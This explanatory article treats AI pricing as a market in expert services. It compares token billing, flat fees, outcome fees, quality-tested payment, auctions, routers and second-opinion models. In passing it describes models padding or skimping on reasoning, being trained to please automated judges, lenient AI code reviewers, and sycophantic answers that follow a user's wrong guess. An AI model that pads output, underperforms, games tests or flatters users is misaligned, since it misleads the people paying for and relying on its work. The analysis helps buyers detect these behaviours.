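Developers still pay by the token in late 2026, and most consumers pay a flat subscription with a usage limit. Some contracts combine the two. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), an interview-style article from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes plans where the customer buys a wallet of credits, commits to a minimum monthly spend in return for lower token prices, or pays a subscription plus a price per token.

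Under these mixed contracts, the vendor's incentive changes with the customer's usage. Suppose a company commits to $10,000 a month at $20 per million tokens, which buys 500 million tokens. If it uses only 400 million, the vendor earns nothing more from extra tokens and gains by generating fewer. Once the company passes 500 million, the vendor earns a margin on every further token. A company that commits to more than it needs has in effect bought a flat subscription, with the same risk of undertreatment.

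Token-based usage limits can also reward padding under a subscription. In March 2026, TSE listed Anthropic's plans at $20 to $200 a month, with the same family of models but different amounts of use. Longer answers cost Anthropic money, but they use up the subscriber's allowance sooner and could prompt an upgrade worth up to $180 more a month. Whether padding would be profitable depends on how many subscribers upgrade and how many leave.

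Coding tools have moved from flat towards metered billing, because an agent can use a few thousand tokens on one request and several million on the next. In June 2025, Cursor replaced the 500 fast requests in its $20 monthly plan with $20 worth of model use at token prices. Some customers ran up unexpected charges, and the company apologized and offered refunds. GitHub Copilot gives subscribers a monthly allowance and, according to TSE, sells further requests at a fixed price each. OpenAI has also switched from per-message charges to token rates in some enterprise agreements.

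A customer whose AI tool switches from a flat fee to usage-based pricing should watch for unnecessary reasoning rather than too little. To recognize it, the customer needs a record of how many tokens each task used before the switch.

### Who chooses the effort level

Customers on metered pricing can usually lower the effort level themselves, which should protect them from padding. Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu (2026) analyze when this works in *Keep, Customize, or Exit*. In their model, a vendor sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning, and the user can keep the default, choose another amount or leave. More reasoning makes a correct answer more likely, but each additional token helps less than the last, costs money and adds to the wait.

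If changing the default is as easy as keeping it, the default has no effect, because users choose the amount that is best for them. If keeping it saves them trouble, the vendor can move it away from their preferred amount until the user's loss equals the value of the convenience. A vendor that profits from each extra token chooses the highest default the user will accept. A vendor that loses enough on each extra token chooses the lowest, so a flat fee should push the default down.

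Suppose the tenant with the lease question would pay 2 cents per request to avoid having to set the effort level. At $40 per million tokens, the vendor can add 500 useless reasoning tokens per request before the tenant would change the setting (ignoring the extra wait). For a company that sends a million requests a month, those tokens cost $20,000 a month, and one engineer can change the setting for every request in minutes. Companies therefore have little reason to leave the effort level at its default.

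Gundogan and his co-authors estimated the link between reasoning and accuracy from tests of two small open-weight models. In their main example, which uses one of these models, the vendor set the default above the user's own choice on all five sets of mathematics and science questions. On two of them, the user would have chosen no extra reasoning at the vendor's price. But the researchers assumed the values of convenience, waiting time and a correct answer, so the example can't show how far real defaults are from what users would choose. Their economic model also has a single type of user, who knows exactly how much reasoning helps. Real users rarely know this, so a vendor could probably steer them further.

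### An outcome contract

Under outcome-based pricing, the buyer doesn't have to monitor how much effort the vendor puts in, but the contract has to define an outcome. Intercom, which sells customer service software, launched its Fin support agent in 2023 at 99 cents per resolution. It counted a request as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help, which could mean that the customer was satisfied or had given up.

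Suppose a shop receives 10,000 support requests in a month and pays its AI vendor $1 per resolution. The agent resolves 60% of them. In another 15%, the customer gives up and the vendor counts the request as resolved. The remaining 25% go to the shop's staff. The shop pays $7,500, of which $1,500 is for unsolved problems, so each real resolution costs $1.25.

The shop can estimate the overpayment by checking 200 requests chosen at random. A reviewer reads each conversation and finds out whether the customer came back, phoned or returned the product. If 30 of the 200 are false resolutions, the estimate is 15%, with a margin of error at 95% confidence of

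1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) = 0.049,

or about five percentage points. The true share is probably between 10% and 20%, so the shop overpaid by roughly $1,000 to $2,000. Halving the margin would take 800 requests. Drawing the 200 only from the 7,500 billed requests is a little more precise, narrowing the margin from about $495 to $415.

The audit works best if the contract reduces the whole bill by the estimated share of false resolutions. A false resolution then earns the vendor nothing on average, even though the shop checks only one request in 50. This is a stronger deterrent than refunding people who complain, because it also covers customers who gave up without complaining. The shop pays less if it labels good answers as failures, so both sides need to agree on a neutral reviewer and on a period, such as a week, within which a repeat request cancels the charge.

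An audit of billed requests won't reveal whether the vendor avoids hard cases. Suppose the vendor earns $1 for each request its agent resolves, and the agent has a 20% chance of resolving a difficult request. If trying costs the vendor 30 cents, it loses 10 cents on average, so it passes the request to the shop's staff. If staff cost the shop $8 per request, an attempt would have saved the shop an average of $1.40 after the fee. The shop could offer a higher fee for difficult requests, but the vendor would then gain by classifying more requests as difficult, as hospitals could with diagnoses.

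### Paying for tested quality

A buyer can also score each answer with an automated test and pay according to the score. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) studies this arrangement for a buyer who wants a vendor's best model but can't see which model wrote an answer. The payments must make the best model the most profitable one for the vendor to use.

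With a test that answers only pass or fail, and a choice between two models, the smallest payment that achieves this is

payment per pass = difference in cost ÷ difference in pass rate.

Suppose the strong model costs the vendor 10 cents per task and passes 90% of the time, while the weak one costs 2 cents and passes 70% of the time. Dividing the 8-cent difference in cost by the 0.2 difference in pass rate gives a payment of 40 cents per pass. The vendor then receives an average of 36 cents per task with the strong model and 28 cents with the weak one, so its profit is 26 cents either way. A slightly higher payment makes the strong model more profitable. The buyer pays an average of 36 cents for work that cost 10 because a single pass is weak evidence of which model did the work. If the weak model passed 85% of the time, the payment would rise to $1.60 per pass.

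Saig and colleagues found this effect in real test results. They calculated contracts for code-writing models from the CodeLlama family, and the easier of two sets of programming problems required higher payments. The models' pass rates were closer together on the easy problems, so it was harder to tell which model had done the work. When the models are almost equally good, the buyer should consider ordering the cheaper one.

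For conversation, the researchers used scores from 1 to 10 that GPT-4 had given to answers from three Llama 2 models. The contract with the smallest maximum payment had three levels: nothing for the worst answers, a base payment for most, and an extra payment for the best.

Buyers don't know a vendor's costs, so Saig and colleagues also designed contracts that buyers can set knowing only an upper limit on the difference in cost between models. This raised payments by about 15% on the programming problems. For conversation, the lowest possible average payment also rose by 15%, and the lowest possible maximum payment rose from $6.16 to $6.63 per million tokens, or about 8% (the paper gives 1.7%). The models in the study are now several generations old and their costs were rough estimates from electricity prices, so the method is more useful than the amounts.

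In a medical experiment by Brosig-Koch, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues (2016), performance pay reduced both overtreatment under fees and undertreatment under fixed payments, and improved patients' health benefit on average. It also displaced some of the concern for patients that participants had shown without it.

An AI vendor could train its model to score well on the buyer's test. If the judge is another language model that gives long answers higher scores, as early ones did, paying for quality would again reward length. Secret test questions and occasional human checks reduce this risk. The buyer could also grade a whole batch of tasks, which gives clearer evidence than a pass on one task, but the vendor could then use the weak model for enough of the tasks that the batch only just passes.

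### An auction for each task

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose a reverse second-price auction to prevent the excess computing they found in token markets. In this auction, the sellers bid, and the payment depends on the second-best bid.

1. The buyer gives an auction platform a few examples of the task.
2. Each vendor chooses how much computing to use, estimates the quality it can deliver, and bids that quality together with a price.
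3. The platform converts quality into money, subtracts the price, and gives the task to the vendor that offers the most value.
4. The buyer pays the value of the winner's quality minus the value that the runner-up offered.

The winner's asking price doesn't affect its payment, so the winner has no reason to ask for more than its cost. It keeps the value it creates beyond the runner-up's offer, so it gains the most by using extra computing only where the improvement is worth the cost. Token counts don't affect the payment, so padding the output or misreporting the count earns nothing.

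In the paper's earlier example, the first vendor can reach 70% accuracy, worth $1.40 to the buyer, at a cost of 25 cents, or 90% at a cost of $1. The second vendor's best offer is worth 50 cents after its costs. In the auction, the first vendor chooses the low setting and receives $1.40 − $0.50 = 90 cents, for a profit of 65 cents. At the high setting, it would receive $1.30, for a profit of 30 cents. The auction eliminates the 35 cents of waste, but the vendor gets all the savings because its only rival is weak. The buyer nets 50 cents, slightly less than the 55 cents from the ordinary market.

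The researchers' simulations of school mathematics problems also show that the buyer's price depends on the competition. The amounts are per 1,000 problems.

| | Older models, token market | Older models, auction | Reasoning models, token market | Reasoning models, auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $1.20 | $0.32 | $0.18 | $0.30 |
| Buyer's value after paying | $5.50 | $7.10 | $7.10 | $7.30 |
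| Vendors' profit | $0.25 | $0.18 | $0.04 | $0.12 |

The auction cut the price by almost three-quarters when nine older models competed, but raised it when only three reasoning models did. Buyers in the second case still gained slightly because they got better value for money.

No one has tried this auction in a real AI market. The platform running it must be able to check the quality vendors promise, which is possible for code with tests but not for the tenant's lease question. Vendors could also collude, since a weak second bid raises the winner's payment. A large company could run a similar auction privately by asking several vendors to bid on a sample of its own tasks.

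### Matching the contract to the buyer

Every contract here leaves the vendor some way to gain at the buyer's expense, so the buyer should choose the one whose distortion costs least or is easiest to detect. The tenant can afford overtreatment, because an unnecessarily long answer wastes 18 cents at the prices used earlier, while bad advice about a lease could cost hundreds of dollars. For one important question, the tenant should prefer paying per token at a high effort level to a flat plan that rewards the vendor for using fewer tokens.

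Small amounts of waste matter more to a company with thousands of similar requests, because 18 cents wasted on each of 100,000 requests is $18,000. If the company can test results automatically, metered pricing is probably best, with a fixed effort level and regular comparisons of settings. Charging by the character would also remove the provider's incentive to miscount visible text. An outcome fee suits a company that can't easily judge effort but can find out whether a problem came back.

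| Contract | Distortion to expect | Warning sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metered tokens with a cap | Padding, or false counts of hidden tokens | Tokens per task rise but accuracy doesn't | Set the effort level explicitly and rerun a fixed set of tasks every month |
| Flat fee | Weaker models or too little reasoning | Accuracy falls on the same tasks | Pay monthly, and insist on a choice of model and effort level |
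| Allowance with paid extra use | Undertreatment below the limit, padding that uses it up | The same work reaches the limit sooner | Record tokens per task and turn off automatic extra charges |
| Outcome fee | False resolutions and avoidance of hard cases | Resolutions and repeat requests rise together | Audit a random sample and deduct the estimated share from the bill |
| Payment for tested quality | Training to please the test | Scores rise but human reviewers see no improvement | Keep the questions secret, replace them often and control for length |
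| Auction for each task | Exaggerated quality or collusion | Delivered quality falls short of the bid, or losing bids become suspiciously weak | Test delivered work and invite new bidders |

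## Second opinions, independent advice and reputation

Whichever contract buyers choose, they can also consult people who don't profit from the sale, such as independent advisers, second experts or earlier customers, and they don't need a regulator to do so.

### Separating diagnosis from treatment

A doctor who can't sell drugs earns nothing by prescribing too many. In controlled hospital visits in China, Lu (2013) randomly varied the patient's insurance and the doctor's incentive. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, insured patients who signaled that they would buy drugs from the doctor's hospital got more expensive prescriptions on average.

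In a laboratory experiment, *Separation of prescription and treatment in health care markets* (Greiner, Zhang and Tang, 2017) compared having the same doctor diagnose and treat the patient with having a second doctor provide the diagnosis for free. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that separating diagnosis from treatment reduced overtreatment by 26% but increased undertreatment by 19%. Efficiency rose by only 5%, which could be due to chance. When the two doctors set their own prices, the total often exceeded what patients could expect to gain, so patients stayed away.

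An adviser who earns nothing from the treatment has no reason to lie, but may also have little reason to work hard on the diagnosis. Bester and Dahm, in *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation*, point out that equal mark-ups on all treatments have the same weakness, because an expert can guess and still earn the mark-up. Paying the expert less when a cheap treatment fails would help, but if only the customer can tell whether it failed, the customer can save money by falsely claiming that it did.

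They show that paying two experts separately solves both problems. Suppose a company hires one AI vendor to diagnose a software fault and another to fix it, and pays $10 in total for the cheap fix. If the fix works, the diagnosing vendor gets $4 and the repairing vendor gets $6. If it fails, the diagnosing vendor gets $1 and the repairing vendor gets $9 but must then provide the expensive fix at no extra charge. The company pays $10 either way, so it has no reason to lie about whether the fix worked, while the diagnosing vendor loses $3 by wrongly recommending the cheap fix. Its fee for recommending the expensive fix has to be between $1 and $4, or it would always recommend the same fix. The scheme fails if the two vendors collude.

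Separation works best when diagnosis and treatment are largely independent tasks, such as prescribing and selling drugs. It is wasteful in surgery, where the surgeon who finds the problem has already opened up the patient. The tenant's lease question is more like surgery, because a model that has worked out how hard the question is has done much of the work of answering it. Separation is better suited to a week-long coding job, where one vendor's model could write the plan and estimate the tokens, and another vendor's model could carry out the plan.

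### Routers and gateways

A gateway that chooses among vendors gives advice that depends on how it earns money, although it looks like an independent adviser. Suppose it can send the tenant's question to a model that costs 2 cents or one that costs 20.

| How the gateway earns money | Profit, 2-cent model | Profit, 20-cent model | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% commission on spending | 0.1 cents | 1 cent | Expensive models |
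| Charges the user 25 cents and pays the vendor | 23 cents | 5 cents | Cheap models |
| Fee of 1 cent per request | 1 cent | 1 cent | Neither |

These fees are invented, and they leave out payments from vendors. A gateway that received a commission from one vendor would have the same incentive as the Indian insurance agents, who seldom recommended a suitable product, so buyers should ask who pays the gateway as well as how much.

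Even an honest router helps only if it can predict which model will be right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested routers on a pool of 15 models and a mixture of benchmark questions. The best single model answered 92.3% correctly, while a perfect router would have reached 96.7%. The most successful real router captured about 9% of that difference, a result that could be due to chance, and two others did worse than the best single model. The last router, the language model GPT-5-mini, read a description of each model's strengths and then sent every question to the same model.

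A router cannot correctly answer a question that every available model gets wrong. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 difficult mathematics problems and found 17 that no model solved. A router can still save money by sending easy questions to cheap models, but before paying for one, a buyer should compare its accuracy with that of the best single model.

### Informed customers and rated shops

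Customers can also try to diagnose the problem themselves. In *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, researchers loosened the memory modules in working laptops and took the laptops to German repair shops. The laptops wouldn't start and gave a series of beeps, which a website linked to a fault in either the memory or the main board. A technician who opened the case could see the real fault and fix it by pushing the modules back in. Each shop received one of five messages, and 117 shops provided a service.

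| What the customer told the shop | Average price |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the cause or price | €38.21 |
| The memory may be faulty (correct) | €44.85 |
| The main board may be faulty (wrong) | €84.50 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €50 | €47.09 |
| Go ahead if it costs less than €200 | €86.86 |

A correct guess did not lower the price, and the small increase could be chance. A wrong guess more than doubled the price, partly because of one €450 bill. Without that bill, the average was €67.10, still 76% above the price for customers who said nothing. The wrong guess shouldn't have created much extra work, since 26 of 30 shops in a later survey said it would not, or probably would not, lengthen the repair. Shops claimed unnecessary work in 22% of cases after a wrong guess or a high price limit, and in 7% of other cases.

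With an AI service, a user's wrong guess is risky even if the vendor is honest, because a sycophantic model may build its answer around the guess. The tenant should first ask whether the clause is enforceable, and mention their own theory only afterwards. A company should also enforce an agent's budget through its account settings, not just state it in the instructions, since about a third of the shops told to stay below €50 charged more.

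Ratings were more useful. The researchers took the same fault to the 58 Berlin shops with the most online reviews. Shops rated below the median charged €59.52 on average, compared with €43.48 for those above it. Most reviewers couldn't have known whether they had been overcharged. Their ratings depended mainly on friendliness and whether the repair worked, but friendlier shops also tended to charge less.

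Yelp's software had flagged 77% of its reviews of these shops as less reliable, and those reviews were more favorable on average than the rest. Shops with many positive flagged reviews charged more, perhaps because a shop willing to fake reviews is also willing to inflate bills.

Friendliness may be a worse guide to an AI service. A vendor can train a model on users' ratings until it is pleasant to everyone, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update, without making it more accurate or lowering its bills.

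### Reputation for leniency

In California's vehicle emissions inspections, customers cared about something other than quality. Drivers had to pass an inspection to register their cars, and the private garages that inspected the cars also sold the repairs that failed cars needed. Garages helped cars pass, even though they could have sold more repairs by failing clean ones. Thomas Hubbard found that inspectors' help reduced the failure rate from about 40% to about 20%.

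Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, tracked Fresno drivers from one car inspection to the next, two years later. Among those who chose garages within a group of 29 neighboring ones both times, 71.7% returned to the same garage after passing and 55.9% after failing. He estimates that failing one more car a month would eventually cost a garage about $98 in monthly inspection revenue, roughly what it earns from three inspections. The loss of future customers therefore gave garages a reason to be lenient.

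Garages had no such reason to help cars pass when a warranty covered the repairs, and new-car dealers did not help recent models pass. Reputation helped drivers get the certificates they wanted, but it was bad for air quality. Hubbard attributes the strength of reputation to drivers' distrust of garages and the ease of switching between them. Many chatbot users also distrust the service and can switch easily.

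Reputation rewards sellers for whatever their customers can observe and want. A developer whose code must pass an AI reviewer before release may prefer the reviewer that raises fewer objections, so if developers choose the tool, vendors gain by making it lenient. To catch lenient emissions inspectors, California sent undercover officials with cars set up to fail. A company can similarly test an AI reviewer by planting 50 known bugs in code submitted for review and counting how many the tool approves.

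### When competition helps

Competition can restrain sellers if it makes a second opinion easy to get. Rasch and Waibel use this to explain why German garages with more competitors nearby overcharged less. But only six of the 124 garages overcharged, so a few different cases could have changed the result. The study of Swiss dentists found no link between the number of dentists nearby and unnecessary treatment.

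In *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013) ran the laboratory experiment in which price competition made fraud worse. They used the same costs and values as the 2011 experiment and let customers choose among four sellers they could recognize. Some customers saw only their own history with each seller, while others saw every customer's history. The table shows how often sellers undertreated in the first nine rounds.

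| | Own history only | Everyone's history |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prices | 31% | 24% |
| Price competition | 58% | 63% |

When prices were fixed, customers tended to leave sellers who had undertreated them, but under price competition those sellers won customers back by charging less. Their average price for the expensive treatment fell from 7.30 before they first undertreated someone to 6.04 afterwards. Publishing everyone's history made no reliable difference to undertreatment.

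An AI price war would also leave vendors with less to lose from a bad reputation. A vendor that makes $10 a month in profit from a subscriber has a strong reason to avoid bad answers that might drive the subscriber away. That reason is only a tenth as strong if competition cuts the profit to $1. Buyers who can measure accuracy are better protected, because they can reject a cheap service that fails too often.

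### Leaderboards and independent testers

A public leaderboard gives buyers a shared history of each model, but its value depends on what it measures. Some leaderboards rank models by which of two answers users prefer. Since people favor long explanations and answers that agree with them, a vendor can climb such a ranking without getting more answers right. Correcting for length, as AlpacaEval does, doesn't remove a preference for flattery or a confident tone.

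A ranking based on checkable answers avoids much of this, though vendors can still train their models for the test. Buyers benefit most from figures they can't easily observe themselves, such as the cost per solved task and how often a model guesses. Artificial Analysis publishes figures of this kind.

The emissions inspectors were separate businesses from the car owners, but the owners chose and paid them. If AI vendors choose their testers in the same way, a strict tester may lose business to a lenient one. Buyers should therefore prefer a tester that buys access like an ordinary customer and earns its money from readers. Where vendors do pay, a neutral body could assign the testers so that leniency doesn't bring in more work.

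### Asking a second model

The threat of a second opinion does little by itself. When the patient in the Swiss study told dentists that he was also waiting for advice from an online service, 27% of them recommended unnecessary treatment, compared with 29% when he didn't mention it. Getting a second opinion is more promising. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a laboratory experiment in which the option of a second opinion reduced overtreatment, and made the market more efficient when the second opinion was cheap.

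A second opinion from another chatbot is very cheap, but it helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 test cases. The models were right about 92% of the time on average. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means that one model's errors say nothing about another's and 1 means that they always fail together. For a group of n models with an average correlation r, the equivalent number of independent models is

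n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r].

By this measure, the three models were worth only 1.41 independent ones.

Suppose the tenant asks two such models a yes-or-no question. If each has an error rate e, the chance that both are wrong is

e² + r × e × (1 − e).

With e = 0.08 and r = 0.56, this is 4.8%, compared with 0.64% for independent errors. The table applies these figures to 1,000 questions and rounds the results.

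| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 846 | 888 |
| Models disagree | 147 | 65 |
| Both models wrong | 6 | 48 |
| Share right when they agree | 99.2% | 94.9% |
| First model's 80 errors that the second exposes | 74 | 32 |

The second model misses about 60% of the first one's errors, so agreement should raise the tenant's confidence from 92% to 95%, not 99%. Disagreement is more informative, because the first model is wrong half the time when the two disagree. A company could send the 65 questions on which they disagree to an expert and catch 32 errors.

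Most other measurements also show that models' errors overlap, though the amount varies with the task. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between models from different companies, but on only 41 questions. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini in how far their answers deviated from the standard on 62 tasks.

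*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) has the most relevant result for the tenant. When several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

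A second opinion from a different vendor's model is less independent than one might expect. Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.46 between families on the mixed questions. A different brand name doesn't guarantee a different model either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. In the same study, more accurate models had more similar errors, so a more accurate model won't necessarily give a better second opinion.

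Asking the same model again helps even less than asking a different one. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. The correlation was 0.91 between repeated answers from one model and 0.59 between answers from different models. By the formula above, 30 answers from different models were worth 1.65 independent ones, while 30 from the same model would be worth about 1.1.

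A weaker model can be a more independent checker, but it raises many false alarms. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones, which were right 66% of the time. If such a model checked the same 1,000 answers, it would catch about 44 of the 80 errors, more than the second leading model. But it would also flag about 304 correct answers, so an expert would have to review 348 cases instead of 65.

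The tenant can get a more independent check from a source that doesn't rely on a model's memory. They could ask the chatbot which law makes the clause unenforceable, then read that law on an official website or show it to a tenants' advice service. If they ask a second chatbot, they should use a new conversation and leave out the first answer so that it doesn't influence the second.
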